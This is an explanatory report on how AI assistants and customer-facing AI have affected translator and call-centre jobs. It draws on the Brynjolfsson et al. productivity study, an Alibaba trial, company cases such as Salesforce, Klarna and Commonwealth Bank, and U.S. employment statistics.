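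In October 2017, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that the occupation would grow by 18% from its 2016 level, to 80,300 jobs in 2026. Steady growth would have meant about 76,700 jobs in 2023 and 79,100 in 2025. The actual number was higher than that in 2023 but about 5,200 lower in 2025. To reach 80,300 in 2026, the occupation would have to add 6,400 jobs in one year, more than it gained in the previous nine years combined.

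The change of direction after 2023 fits the freelance studies and does not contradict Frey's estimate that Google Translate had already prevented many jobs. Hundreds of millions of people were already using Google Translate when the government published its 18% forecast, so that figure was not an estimate of what would have happened without machine translation.

Reassuring accounts sounded plausible for so long partly because the official job total did not yet show the work that freelancers on the platforms had been losing since at least 2017. In June 2024 Michigan Public, an American radio network, told its audience that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". This was correct judging by the total of 78,300 for the previous year. The network also rightly rejected predictions that AI would wipe out the profession, which translators had heard since Google Translate's early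 days.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects 75,400 jobs in 2035, 2% more than in 2025 but still fewer than in 2023. It expects part of the demand to be for military interpreters and for American Sign Language interpreters, because more deaf people are using video relay services to make calls. The forecast could therefore come true even if the number of people translating written texts keeps falling.

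## Did AI assistants help call-centre workers, and did those workers keep their jobs?

AI assistants made many support workers faster, especially new ones. It is much harder to say whether those workers kept their jobs, because the researchers who measured the gains did not count jobs. Their evidence on output is still far better than the evidence for translators, whose losses researchers had to estimate from Google searches and freelance platforms. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, final version 2025) used monthly records of individual workers, provided by a vendor and one of its buyers.

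### How an assistant tool learns from the best workers

During a chat, an assistant tool shows the support worker possible replies and links to the company's instructions. The vendor in the study further trained a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, on many past support chats. Labels on the chats showed whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company that bought the tool considered that worker a top performer. The model could learn from these chats which replies tended to solve problems quickly and how the best workers wrote. The vendor also trained it to favour replies that expressed empathy.

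Much of what top workers do is hard to put in a manual. For example, they often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong one. A model can learn such habits from many chats without anyone writing them down.

The tool also uses what the customer has already written. Suppose a business owner complains that she can't track her employees' hours on business trips. The premium version of the software includes this feature, so if she has it, the worker has to find the fault. If she has the standard version, she needs to upgrade.

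Only the worker sees the suggestions, and they can send, edit or ignore them. Workers in the study followed 38% of suggestions on average. The tool offers nothing when it has too little training data on a problem, and 30 to 40% of chats normally got no suggestion.

### What changed at one software company

The buyer was a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of its support workers were in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 support workers, of whom 1,636 got the tool, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. They measured output as cases resolved per hour, which was available only for workers whose employers recorded whether each problem had been solved.

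A simple comparison exaggerates the AI assistant's benefit. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 cases an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by workers who never got it. But the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, and people also get faster with practice.

The company introduced the tool slowly, which made a fairer comparison possible. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two of the vendor's employees taught these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid longer waits for customers, so colleagues who did the same job got the tool in different months.

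In an invented example, Ana gets the tool in November and Ben gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.2 to 2.6 cases an hour and Ben goes from 1.8 to 1.9. Ben's gain of 0.1 is an estimate of how much Ana would have gained from the season and ordinary practice alone. Subtracting it from her gain of 0.4 gives an estimated effect of 0.3 cases an hour for the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that Ana and Ben would have improved at the same pace without the tool. The INSEAD researchers used it to study freelance translators.

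That assumption would fail if managers gave the tool first to people who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the date a worker's team first got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that worker. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 cases an hour. They also found gains of about the usual size among 22 workers the company had picked at random for a pilot in August 2020.

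The table gives the main results, after allowing for differences between workers, months and levels of experience.

| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | –3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats in which the worker solved the problem | 82% | +1.3 points, possibly chance |
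| Customers who would recommend the worker, minus those who would not | 80% | No meaningful change |

Most of the gain came from shorter chats and from workers handling more of them at once. The tool saved the most time, 14%, on moderately rare problems. Few workers had much experience with these, but they came up often enough for the model to learn from them.

### Beginners gained and top workers did not

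The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more cases an hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

The best workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may distract these workers, or that sending an adequate reply is easier than writing a better one. Top workers still followed the suggestions more often over time, which could eventually make the tool worse because it learns from their chats.

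Less experienced workers seem to have learned from the tool rather than only copying its replies. The evidence comes from outages, when workers had to write without it. In outages a month after workers got the tool, they were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they finished chats sooner than they used to. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Outages were rare, and customers may have had unusual problems during them, so these estimates are rough.

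Customers also became more polite. Software scored the tone of their messages from –1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average score was 0.14, and the tool raised it by 0.18, a large change. Customers also asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. This may be partly because the tool helped workers, particularly those in the Philippines, write more fluent English.

Among workers with less than six months' experience, access to the tool was associated with a fall in staff turnover of about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are less confident in this result than in their others, because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. They also could not compare the same worker before and after getting the tool, because a person leaves a job only once.

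### What the study did not measure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not set out to measure generative AI's effect on total employment or wages. They had no data on pay, on how many workers the company wanted or on the skills of the people it hired.

Like a field experiment, the study could not have detected a change in the number of jobs, because a hiring freeze would affect both workers with the tool and workers without it. If the company had decided in January 2021 to employ a tenth fewer people, the study could still have found a 15% gain per worker.

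The lower turnover suggests that individuals stayed longer, but a company can keep its people longer while employing fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company they studied could have handled the same number of cases with 12% fewer hours of work. They also cite industry estimates that 60% of support workers leave each year, or about 5% a month. At that rate, a company that stopped refilling vacancies would be 12% smaller in less than three months without dismissing anyone. If the tool cut turnover by 40% among all workers, the same reduction would take about four months.

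The researchers also describe how the tool could create work. Shorter waits might bring in more cases, and a company might hire more beginners if they become productive sooner. But the researchers think a company might instead develop stronger AI that replaces its support workers altogether. The study's data do not show which of these happened.

#### Pay and the people who trained the tool

Managers told the researchers that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay. Most bonuses depended on chats per hour and the share of problems solved, so managers believed the tool might have raised some workers' pay. However, companies commonly raise their targets when too many workers meet them.

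Higher targets would hurt the best workers most. A beginner who had become a third faster might still meet them, but a top worker whose output had not risen could lose part of a bonus. Top workers had also written many of the chats that made the tool useful to everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data, and suggest that rewarding people for helping to train the models could become important.

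Autor and Thompson's argument implies that support workers' wages could also fall, now that a beginner with the tool can do work that used to take six months' experience. The study confirms the change in skill but can't show how it affected pay.

### A larger trial with a much smaller gain

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a similar tool more rigorously and found a much smaller gain in speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the company randomly gave the tool to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers for four weeks in early 2024. All had been in the job for less than a year. The tool suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

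Chats were 1.1% shorter for workers with access, or about five seconds off a chat of nearly eight minutes. The comparable reduction at the American company was 8.5%. Customers rated the workers slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but they still came back with the same problem within three days after nearly four in ten chats, as often as before.

Workers used the tool's suggestions in fewer than three chats in ten, and 18% of those with access never used them. Ni and colleagues estimate that chats were about 4% shorter when workers used a suggestion. The tool probably also had less to add than at the American company, because Alibaba's chats were short and followed standard procedures, a chatbot had already tried to solve each problem, and workers could search a library of ready-made replies. Alibaba's model was more recent than the American vendor's, so a newer model does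 not guarantee a larger gain.

The best workers again did worse with the tool. Ratings fell among the fifth who had been rated highest before the trial, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These workers handled several chats at once, and when they used the tool they stayed away from each chat for longer. Quality has now fallen among the best workers at two companies with different products, so the loss is unlikely to be chance.

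The trial can't show what happened to jobs, because Alibaba gave the tool to all its support workers the day after the trial ended, leaving no group without it for a longer comparison. But if a company saves only about 1% of chat time, it has little reason to cut staff because of the tool alone.

Beginners don't always gain most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales workers and 3,144 customers, in which the software and the salesperson worked one after the other instead of together on each reply. Skilled workers benefited most and reported more motivation and satisfaction, while less skilled workers reported stress and lower morale. The number of workers was small, but the experiment suggests that how work is divided between person and software affects who gains.

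### Verizon before and after

Verizon, the American telephone company, began using an AI assistant built with Google's models in July 2024 and had it running at full scale by January 2025. That April, the journalist Cai reported that calls had become shorter and that sales through the 28,000-person service team had risen by nearly 40%. Sampath Sowmyanarayan, who ran Verizon's consumer business, said the company was "reskilling in real time from customer care agents to selling agents".

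Verizon used the time the tool saved to give its workers other work that brought in money, which is one way augmentation could preserve jobs. But the sales figure is the company's own and has no comparison group, so other changes at Verizon may account for some of the rise.

In November 2025, Verizon was planning to cut about 15,000 of its roughly 99,600 jobs, mostly through layoffs, according to Fortune (2025). It would be the largest cut in the company's history. People familiar with the plan attributed it to costs and competition, so it isn't evidence that the assistant tool eliminated any jobs. But it shows that a successful assistant tool doesn't protect workers at the company that buys it from cuts made for other reasons.

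Verizon has since made a larger change than introducing the assistant tool. Google's software now handles most of the company's incoming consumer calls and chats, according to CX Today's *Google Cloud and Verizon Double Down on AI-Powered Customer Experience*. This is meant to let staff focus on cases that need more personal attention.

### Less stress, or more monitoring?

Vendors also promise better jobs. The software company Calabrio describes support work as a skilled profession that people once saw as a high-pressure job "focused on scripts and speed", according to Digital IT News' *Calabrio Voice of the Agent Report 2025*. Calabrio bases this on its own survey of more than 500 people in the industry.

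The politer customers and lower turnover at the American software company suggest that an AI assistant can make the job more pleasant. But vendors also sell software that listens to calls, scores workers on their tone, speaking speed and use of the script, and alerts managers. Workers tend to dislike it. In 2023, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an American union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members with Cornell and McMaster universities. Salaam told US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* that most respondents thought automated feedback increased their stress. Workers also complained that the software misrecognised some accents and that its scripts sometimes recommended the wrong solution, for which managers could discipline them.

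In the same survey, tools that look up product or customer information, or help with training, were associated with higher job satisfaction. The tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is mostly of this kind. Salaam is the union's secretary-treasurer and has an interest in showing harm, which makes the favourable result more credible. But the survey covers only union members, and it can't show whether the tools caused the stress or whether stressful workplaces bought more of them.

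*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 support workers at a call centre run by a Chinese power-grid company. The interviews suggest that even an assistant tool can add to the strain. It spared the workers some typing and memorising, but they had to learn how to use it and comply with new requirements, and some of the new burdens were psychological.

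#### The buyer's part in stress

Much of the effect on stress depends on how employers use the information from monitoring. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) found that call centres could reduce stress and burnout by using monitoring to develop workers' skills rather than to discipline them. It also found that workers who feared their employer would outsource their jobs were more stressed. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021), a study of 1,894 American call-centre workers, found that unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by pressing for fairer monitoring. Both studies came before ChatGPT, but newer software makes monitoring cheaper, which makes their findings more relevant.

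Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* reports that workers who had used AI advice felt more in control when their employer let them overrule the software. Its feedback was useful to them as coaching but seemed arbitrary when it counted towards their evaluation. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who had concerns about the technology but traced them mainly to managers, workplace culture and their employers' business models.

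A vendor cannot guarantee that workers will be less stressed or keep their jobs, because both depend on the buyer. But a vendor makes harsh monitoring easier if it sells dashboards that flag individual workers to their managers.

Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University, thinks the job is getting harder. He told Isaacs (2026, *Angry callers, complex calls*) that chatbots now take the simple questions and leave workers with complicated problems and angry callers. He reports that many workers are on medication and that more are taking stress leave, but he gives no figures. His account is compatible with the finding that customers became politer. At the American company, the tool helped workers reply better, whereas O'Brady is describing customers who struggled with a chatbot before they reached a person.

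O'Brady also describes how AI can lead to people losing their jobs without making anyone faster. Language models can now transcribe a worker's calls, so a manager who wants to dismiss someone for complaining or taking too much leave can search the transcripts for mistakes. Even top performers make mistakes, and he says arbitrators often don't recognise that the manager singled the worker out. Some union contracts restrict the use of performance data for discipline, and one forbids keyword searches of calls. In cases his team studied in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor only teams, not individuals.

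The evidence on pay is the weakest. India is one of the countries to which American companies send the most support work, and *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) still treats as an open question whether wages in AI-assisted jobs there rise, fall or stay the same.

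## What happened when companies let AI answer customers directly?

Several large companies ended up with fewer support workers, and two later reversed some of their cuts. Nobody has studied these companies as closely as Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the software company with the assistant tool. The evidence is executives' remarks, company statements, leaks to journalists and complaints from a union, and most of these sources have something to gain.

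| Company | Change in support staff | How the company made the cut | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | About 9,000 to 5,000 in a year | Unfilled vacancies and transfers, by its own account | No known reversal |
| Klarna | Unknown | Hiring pause and layoffs | Hired support workers again in 2025 |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | 45 jobs in Australia | Redundancies | Withdrew the cut within weeks |
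| Commonwealth Bank, 2026 | Hundreds of contractors in Johannesburg | Smaller contract | Says it added over 140 jobs in Australia |
| Uber | 10% cut in July 2026 | Job cuts | Too early to tell |
| Microsoft | Reportedly 50,000 to 40,000 over several years | Unknown | No known reversal |

### From suggesting replies to closing cases

Customer-facing AI can finish a case that an assistant tool would leave to a support worker. When Salesforce introduced its Agentforce software in September 2024, Fortune (2024) described it as a step beyond chatbots that answer questions but can't complete tasks with several steps and decisions. A chatbot might explain a shop's refund rules. The newer software can also find the order, check it against the rules and pay the refund, if the company connects it to its order and payment systems. Ashish Nagar of Level AI told Carey that this connection is the main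 obstacle: "It's the API, not the AI". An API is the interface through which one program uses another.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's system, built with Microsoft, combines both kinds of AI. As Microsoft describes it, a central program identifies what the customer wants and chooses who should answer. A chatbot takes simple questions. For questions about the bank's published information, the software looks up the current text and writes its answer from that. Fraud disputes follow a fixed series of steps because they are regulated. If the customer's language suggests they are vulnerable, the program passes the conversation to a person, along with a summary and suggested replies. Support workers get help from the AI only in this last case.

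The vendors' promise to augment workers depended on a person staying in the task. When software closes a case alone, there is no worker to augment, so the promise fails for that case even in its weakest sense. Growth also protects fewer jobs, because new customers create work for people only when they bring cases the software can't close.

Matthias Goehler, a technology executive at the customer service software company Zendesk, told Communications of the ACM that he believes in 80% automation. "There will be humans, but their roles will change," he said. That could still mean large job cuts. If the other 20% of cases take twice as long as the automated ones, the software would do two thirds of the work, and a company with 100 support workers and unchanged demand would need about 33.

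Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely pitch call-centre AI as a way to lower labour costs, according to a July 2026 report quoted in Slashdot's *AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun*. This fits the Forrester studies that Google commissioned for buyers, in which most of the labour savings came from calls and chats that never reached a worker.

### Salesforce

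Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, and it is also a large user of its own products. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, therefore knew his company's plans for Agentforce, whereas vendors usually don't know their buyers' plans. Salesforce put Agentforce on its help site at the start of 2025.

That July, Benioff wrote in the Financial Times that humans "must remain at the center of the story". According to ITPro, he added that some jobs would go away and new ones would emerge. Ma (2025) reported in *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce* that Salesforce had moved thousands of employees to other work and filled 51% of its first-quarter vacancies internally.

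Benioff went further that month in a Fortune interview, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment* (Kahn, 2025). He said that "the humans are not going away" because a person still had to check the work of language models, which were perhaps 50 or 60% accurate on their own and reached 90% with Salesforce's data. He also disagreed with AI executives who predicted mass job losses, and said that as head of a 75,000-person company he could not see how to replace people wholesale.

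The same interview contained signs that support jobs were disappearing. Salesforce had stopped hiring additional support workers, and its support costs had fallen by 17%. Kahn asked whether former support workers were moving to other roles or the workforce was shrinking. Benioff said he was constantly moving people around, and gave no number.

He gave one on a podcast about a month later, saying Salesforce had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Burleigh (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service jobs*, called this a change of tune. The change was probably smaller than it looked, because Benioff was comparing the team with its size a year earlier. If the team shrank evenly over that year, more than 3,000 of the 4,000 jobs had already gone when he spoke to Kahn.

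Benioff's July statement was true in that people stayed involved, since 5,000 still worked in support. But it would have misled any support worker who took it to mean the team would not shrink. He was describing his own company, which was already cutting support jobs.

#### Layoffs or unfilled vacancies?

NDTV's *Salesforce Lays Off 4,000 Employees, CEO Marc Benioff Explains Why* (2025) treated the whole reduction as layoffs, but a Salesforce spokesperson told Burleigh that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support jobs when people left. It had also moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success, which helps customers use what they have bought.

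Hundreds of transfers account for less than a quarter of the 4,000 jobs. In theory, attrition could explain the rest. About 5% of call-centre support workers leave each month, according to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. At that rate, a team of 9,000 that hired no replacements would have about 4,900 people after a year. But Salesforce calls its support workers engineers, and engineers probably leave less often than call-centre workers. The spokesperson did not say whether the company had also dismissed people.

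#### How good was the service?

Benioff said on the podcast that AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). These are Salesforce's own figures, and they compare different conversations. If the AI took mostly simple questions, it should have scored higher than the people who got the hard ones, so equal scores may mean that it did worse. A former Salesforce employee disputed Benioff's account in a widely shared post, calling the company's AI "not ready for primetime".

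Kahn reported that AI resolved 85% of Salesforce's customer service enquiries, although AI and people each handled half of the conversations. These figures can both be right if the 85% counts only the AI's own conversations that it finished without help. The AI would then have resolved a little over 40% of all conversations, close to the 44% fall in the number of support workers.

The 17% fall in costs seems small given that Salesforce lost 4,000 people. The software costs money, and Salesforce may have cut mostly lower-paid jobs. The cost figure may also cover months when most of those people still worked there.

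Mitchell notes that Salesforce's rival ServiceNow, which also sells AI for customer service, had kept its headcount steady although its software dealt with 75% of queries. Salesforce has since invested more in replacing support work. In June 2026 it announced that it would buy Fin, formerly Intercom, whose software resolves customers' queries from start to finish by chat, email and phone, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce cut jobs again that month, including some in the Agentforce team (Sunil, 2026). In September its home page advertised "Same team" and, further down, "Agents that resolve work end-to-end".

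### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in 2024 that its AI could do the work of 700 support workers. According to CX Dive, it paused hiring and laid off support workers, then resumed hiring support workers in 2025. Mitchell writes that the company reportedly had to ask marketing, engineering and legal staff to answer phones.

Klarna's experience doesn't prove that AI can't replace support workers, though people often cite it as proof. The company kept using its AI after it began rehiring, and in September 2025 Burleigh still described the software as doing the work of 700 people. That claim may have been accurate about the volume of work but a poor guide to staffing, because the cases that software can't finish don't arrive in numbers or at times that are easy to staff for. Klarna has not shown how many people it let go or rehired, so nobody can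 say how much of the cut it reversed.

By early 2026 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was describing human help as a "VIP experience", provided through a customer service model like Uber's. Uber's drivers choose their own hours and have no guarantee of work. If Klarna's new support workers are on similar terms, some of the jobs that returned are worse than before, and a count of rehired people would not show this.

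### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, first presented AI to the public as a way to improve service. In November 2024 it said generative AI would make its messaging service faster and more precise, and would help with the 10% of enquiries that the existing system could not answer (Commonwealth Bank, 2024). Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the new chatbot, Hey CommBank, raised fears for many of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre jobs.

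In July 2025 the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot for phone calls. *CBA to axe call centre jobs in AI-fuelled reductions* (O'Neill, 2025) reports that the Finance Sector Union put the total at 90. A spokesman said the bank's investment in technology was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports.

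That number was small. Microsoft gives the bank's volume as 50,000 phone calls a day, or 350,000 a week, so the bot would have removed about 0.6% of them. The bank planned to cut 45 jobs, or about 1.9% of its contact-centre staff, which was about three times the share of calls it thought it had saved. An ordinary busy week could have cancelled out the saving.

Union members reported that calls were in fact rising, and the union took a complaint to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cut. It told Information Age that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The workers could stay, move to another job in the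 bank or leave with a payment. Some later accounts attribute the rise in calls to the bot, but the bank conceded only that calls had risen.

#### The contractors in Johannesburg

A year later the bank cut back its offshore support contractors, whom Australian labour law barely covers. The outsourcing company Nutun had supplied workers near Johannesburg to answer the bank's online chats. Current and former Nutun workers told Bloomberg that AI handled more and more of their work while the bank scaled back the contract, according to Brunskill in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*. Hundreds lost their jobs. One person familiar with the operation estimated that the bank would save tens of millions of dollars a year.

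The bank replied that it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centres in six months. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026) gives the claim as more than 140 people hired. Those hires may not all have been new jobs, because call centres constantly have to replace workers who leave. Even if all 140 jobs were new, they were in a different country from the jobs lost, and there were probably fewer of them.

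The contractors had little of the protection that saved the 45 jobs in 2025. People Matters points out that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy rules in Australia's Fair Work Act. Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce*, published in February 2026, had warned that AI's effect on jobs would be "uneven" and the pace of change "highly uncertain". This was more candid than most impact statements, but the retraining the bank offered alongside it was for its own employees.

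Press coverage makes AI's share of the chat work seem clearer than it is. News reports say that the system resolved almost nine in ten conversations without a person. Microsoft says that 84.6% of "self-service messaging interactions" ended in the messaging channel in May 2026. That figure excludes phone calls and may exclude customers who asked for a person at once. The bank's 2024 announcement also implied that its older system could already answer 90% of messages. The 2024 and 2026 measures may differ, but a high resolution rate was evidently not new in 2026 and can't by itself explain why the bank needed so many fewer contractors.

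Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* that Nutun planned to launch Zoey, software that collects debts, worldwide in November 2026. The company now makes the same promise as the AI vendors, saying Zoey will augment its workforce rather than replace it.

### Uber and Microsoft

In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, the department that runs its customer support. People who ask for help in Uber's app are sent to a chatbot first. A spokesperson told journalists that the cuts would "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". An internal memo quoted by Carey said that Uber could not "scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes". These statements suggest that Uber was reorganising to prepare for AI, more than that its software had already made those jobs unnecessary. Uber has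 not said how many jobs it would have cut without AI, and no earlier promise from Uber to its support workers is known.

In 2023 Microsoft made its best-known promise, telling office workers that they would always be in control of Copilot. Its customer support is a separate business, where software can deal with a customer without a human agent. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, shrank from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years. The figures came from one unnamed person, without exact dates or a breakdown of layoffs, attrition and smaller contracts.

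Microsoft has been more open about its savings. Judson Althoff, who runs its sales and service operations, told colleagues that AI had saved over $500 million in its call centres in a year and made customers and employees more satisfied, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025). In April 2026 he put the saving at about $750 million a year. Divided among 10,000 lost jobs, that is $75,000 a job, much more than a contractor in a low-wage country costs. Some of the saving must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from not hiring people Microsoft would otherwise have hired as its business grew. Those jobs would not show up in a comparison of headcounts.

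Althoff illustrated the technology with a child's Xbox breaking in the middle of the night. The software would have provided a new service and replaced no one if nobody had been available to help at that hour, but it would have taken over the work of any night shift Microsoft had been paying.

### How many companies have cut support staff?

These cases can't show how common such cuts are. Journalists wrote about them because the companies were famous and had cut jobs. Reversals attract attention in the same way, but a company that installs a chatbot and keeps its staff rarely makes the news.

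In a Gartner survey published in December 2025, 55% of customer service leaders said their headcount was steady while they served more customers, according to CX Dive. One in five had cut the number of support workers, and a quarter had stopped refilling vacancies.

The "one in five" figure understates the effect because it leaves out companies that shrank their support staff through attrition. Salesforce attributed its loss of 4,000 jobs to attrition, and it might have put itself in this second group. If the two groups do not overlap, 45% of the companies were reducing their support staff or letting it shrink. The survey may also miss outsourced workers, such as the contractors in Johannesburg.

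The 55% of companies that kept their support headcount steady while handling more customers, perhaps with the help of AI, are the best evidence for the vendors' promise. But a survey taken once can't show whether those companies would have hired more people without AI. The survey also counts companies, not workers, so an employer with 50 support workers can count as much as one with 5,000.

Wider counts of call-centre jobs show different trends. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, found that overseas employment was still growing. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the worldwide total 5.3% below its peak in December 2023.

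#### Will the companies rehire?

Gartner predicts that half of the companies that laid off workers because of AI will rehire by 2027, under new job titles. Emily Potosky, one of its researchers, told CX Dive that the rehired people would probably do "the exact same work". She thinks companies that cut staff too fast will face worse service, damaged reputations and legal disputes, and will need people to deal with these problems.

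The forecast is better than most because it includes a share and a year. It will still be hard to check, because a company that dismisses "support representatives" and later hires "customer advisers" may not call this rehiring. Klarna fits the pattern. IBM does too, in another kind of work. According to Information Age, it rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources department with AI. Salesforce had shown no sign of rehiring a year after its cut.

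Potosky also does not expect the old staffing levels to return. She says customer service leaders "are still going to have to reduce headcount over time", and Gartner advises them to do it gradually. Gartner's clients include these leaders, so it has a reason to recommend a plan they can present to their superiors.

### When companies blame AI for other cuts

Potosky says that most layoffs in 2025 had nothing to do with AI. She attributes them to US federal government cuts and to companies that had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. The consultancy Challenger, which tracks the reasons employers give for layoffs, found that they cited AI for fewer than 55,000 planned job cuts that year. That count would leave out jobs that companies stopped refilling, so it can be too low as well as too high.

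Where AI did play a part, Potosky says, companies mostly cut jobs in advance to free up money for AI that they hoped would work later. Another Gartner survey suggests this is risky, since only 11% of the technology leaders it asked said their most mature generative AI project had fully met its main goal. These workers lose their jobs because of AI, but their remaining colleagues have to do the work because no software has taken it over.

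This is close to what the union says happened at Commonwealth Bank in 2025. Its national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs". The rising calls and overtime partly support her, because they show that the voice bot had not replaced 45 people, but they don't show that the bank knew this. The bank may have believed its own estimate of 2,000 fewer calls, and the union gains members' support by describing a mistake as a deception.

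Headlines can also suggest that AI played a larger role in job cuts than the company claims. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, describes another round of cuts at the same bank. Automation directly affected six of the 43 jobs the bank cut at its subsidiary Bankwest.

Other companies deny a plausible link between AI and their job cuts. Hyatt, the hotel chain, cut 30% of its own support staff in the Americas in 2025 and has used AI to change reservations and send receipts. The head of its AI team said that lower support costs were "clearly a driver" of the technology, but a Hyatt spokesperson said the job cuts were unrelated to it. Bloomberg still included Hyatt among its examples. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing when Hyatt began using the software and how many enquiries it handled.

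Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. Executives are under pressure to show investors that they are using AI, and cuts are easier to announce as progress than as the result of weak sales or too much hiring. A company that sells AI also advertises its own product when it attributes cuts to AI. But a company that fears the reaction of its employees, its customers or a union may prefer not to mention AI.

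In July 2025 Benioff complained that executives were planting "scary narratives" about AI layoffs, and wondered what AI they could be using. Weeks later he credited AI with cutting 4,000 jobs at Salesforce. Salesforce's explanation is more believable than the bank's in 2025, because Salesforce reported that fewer cases were reaching its staff, whereas the bank's staff were working overtime. But the case numbers are Salesforce's own, and the company was selling Agentforce to other businesses when it published them.

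## What do employment and wage figures show for customer service work?

Customer service employment in the United States is falling. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 2,814,000 customer service jobs in 2024 and projected that the number would fall by 153,700 by 2034. A year later, it estimated that there were 2,666,000 in 2025. That is a drop of 148,000 jobs in one year, or 96% of the loss the agency had projected over ten years.

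### Did the jobs disappear, or did the count change?

These figures come from the projections series, which includes self-employed people. The agency publishes a new version every year, so a revision could cause a sudden drop, but the employer survey shows most of the same fall. Customer service employment dropped by 130,180, or 4.8%, between May 2024 and May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a reprinted Bloomberg story. Changes to the survey do not explain the drop either. In its release for May 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that a government shutdown had delayed the work, but that employers had replied at the normal rate and the agency had made no other changes.

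FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, provides a third count, based on interviews with households. It gives the number of full-time employees in customer service. The table compares it with the other two counts. The employer-survey figure for 2024 is the 2025 figure plus the reported loss.

| Year | Employer survey (May) | Projections series | Household survey, full-time only |
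|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 1,863,000 |
| 2022 | – | – | 2,097,000 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | – | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 2,814,000 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 2,666,000 | 1,928,000 |

Customer service employment fell 9.2% between 2023 and 2025 in the employer survey and 10.6% in the household survey. Unlike in the employer survey, nearly all of the loss in the household survey came in the first year, but its year-to-year changes are imprecise because it covers far fewer people. The household survey also shows more full-time workers in 2025 than in 2021, so part of the recent fall may have reversed a hiring boom after the pandemic.

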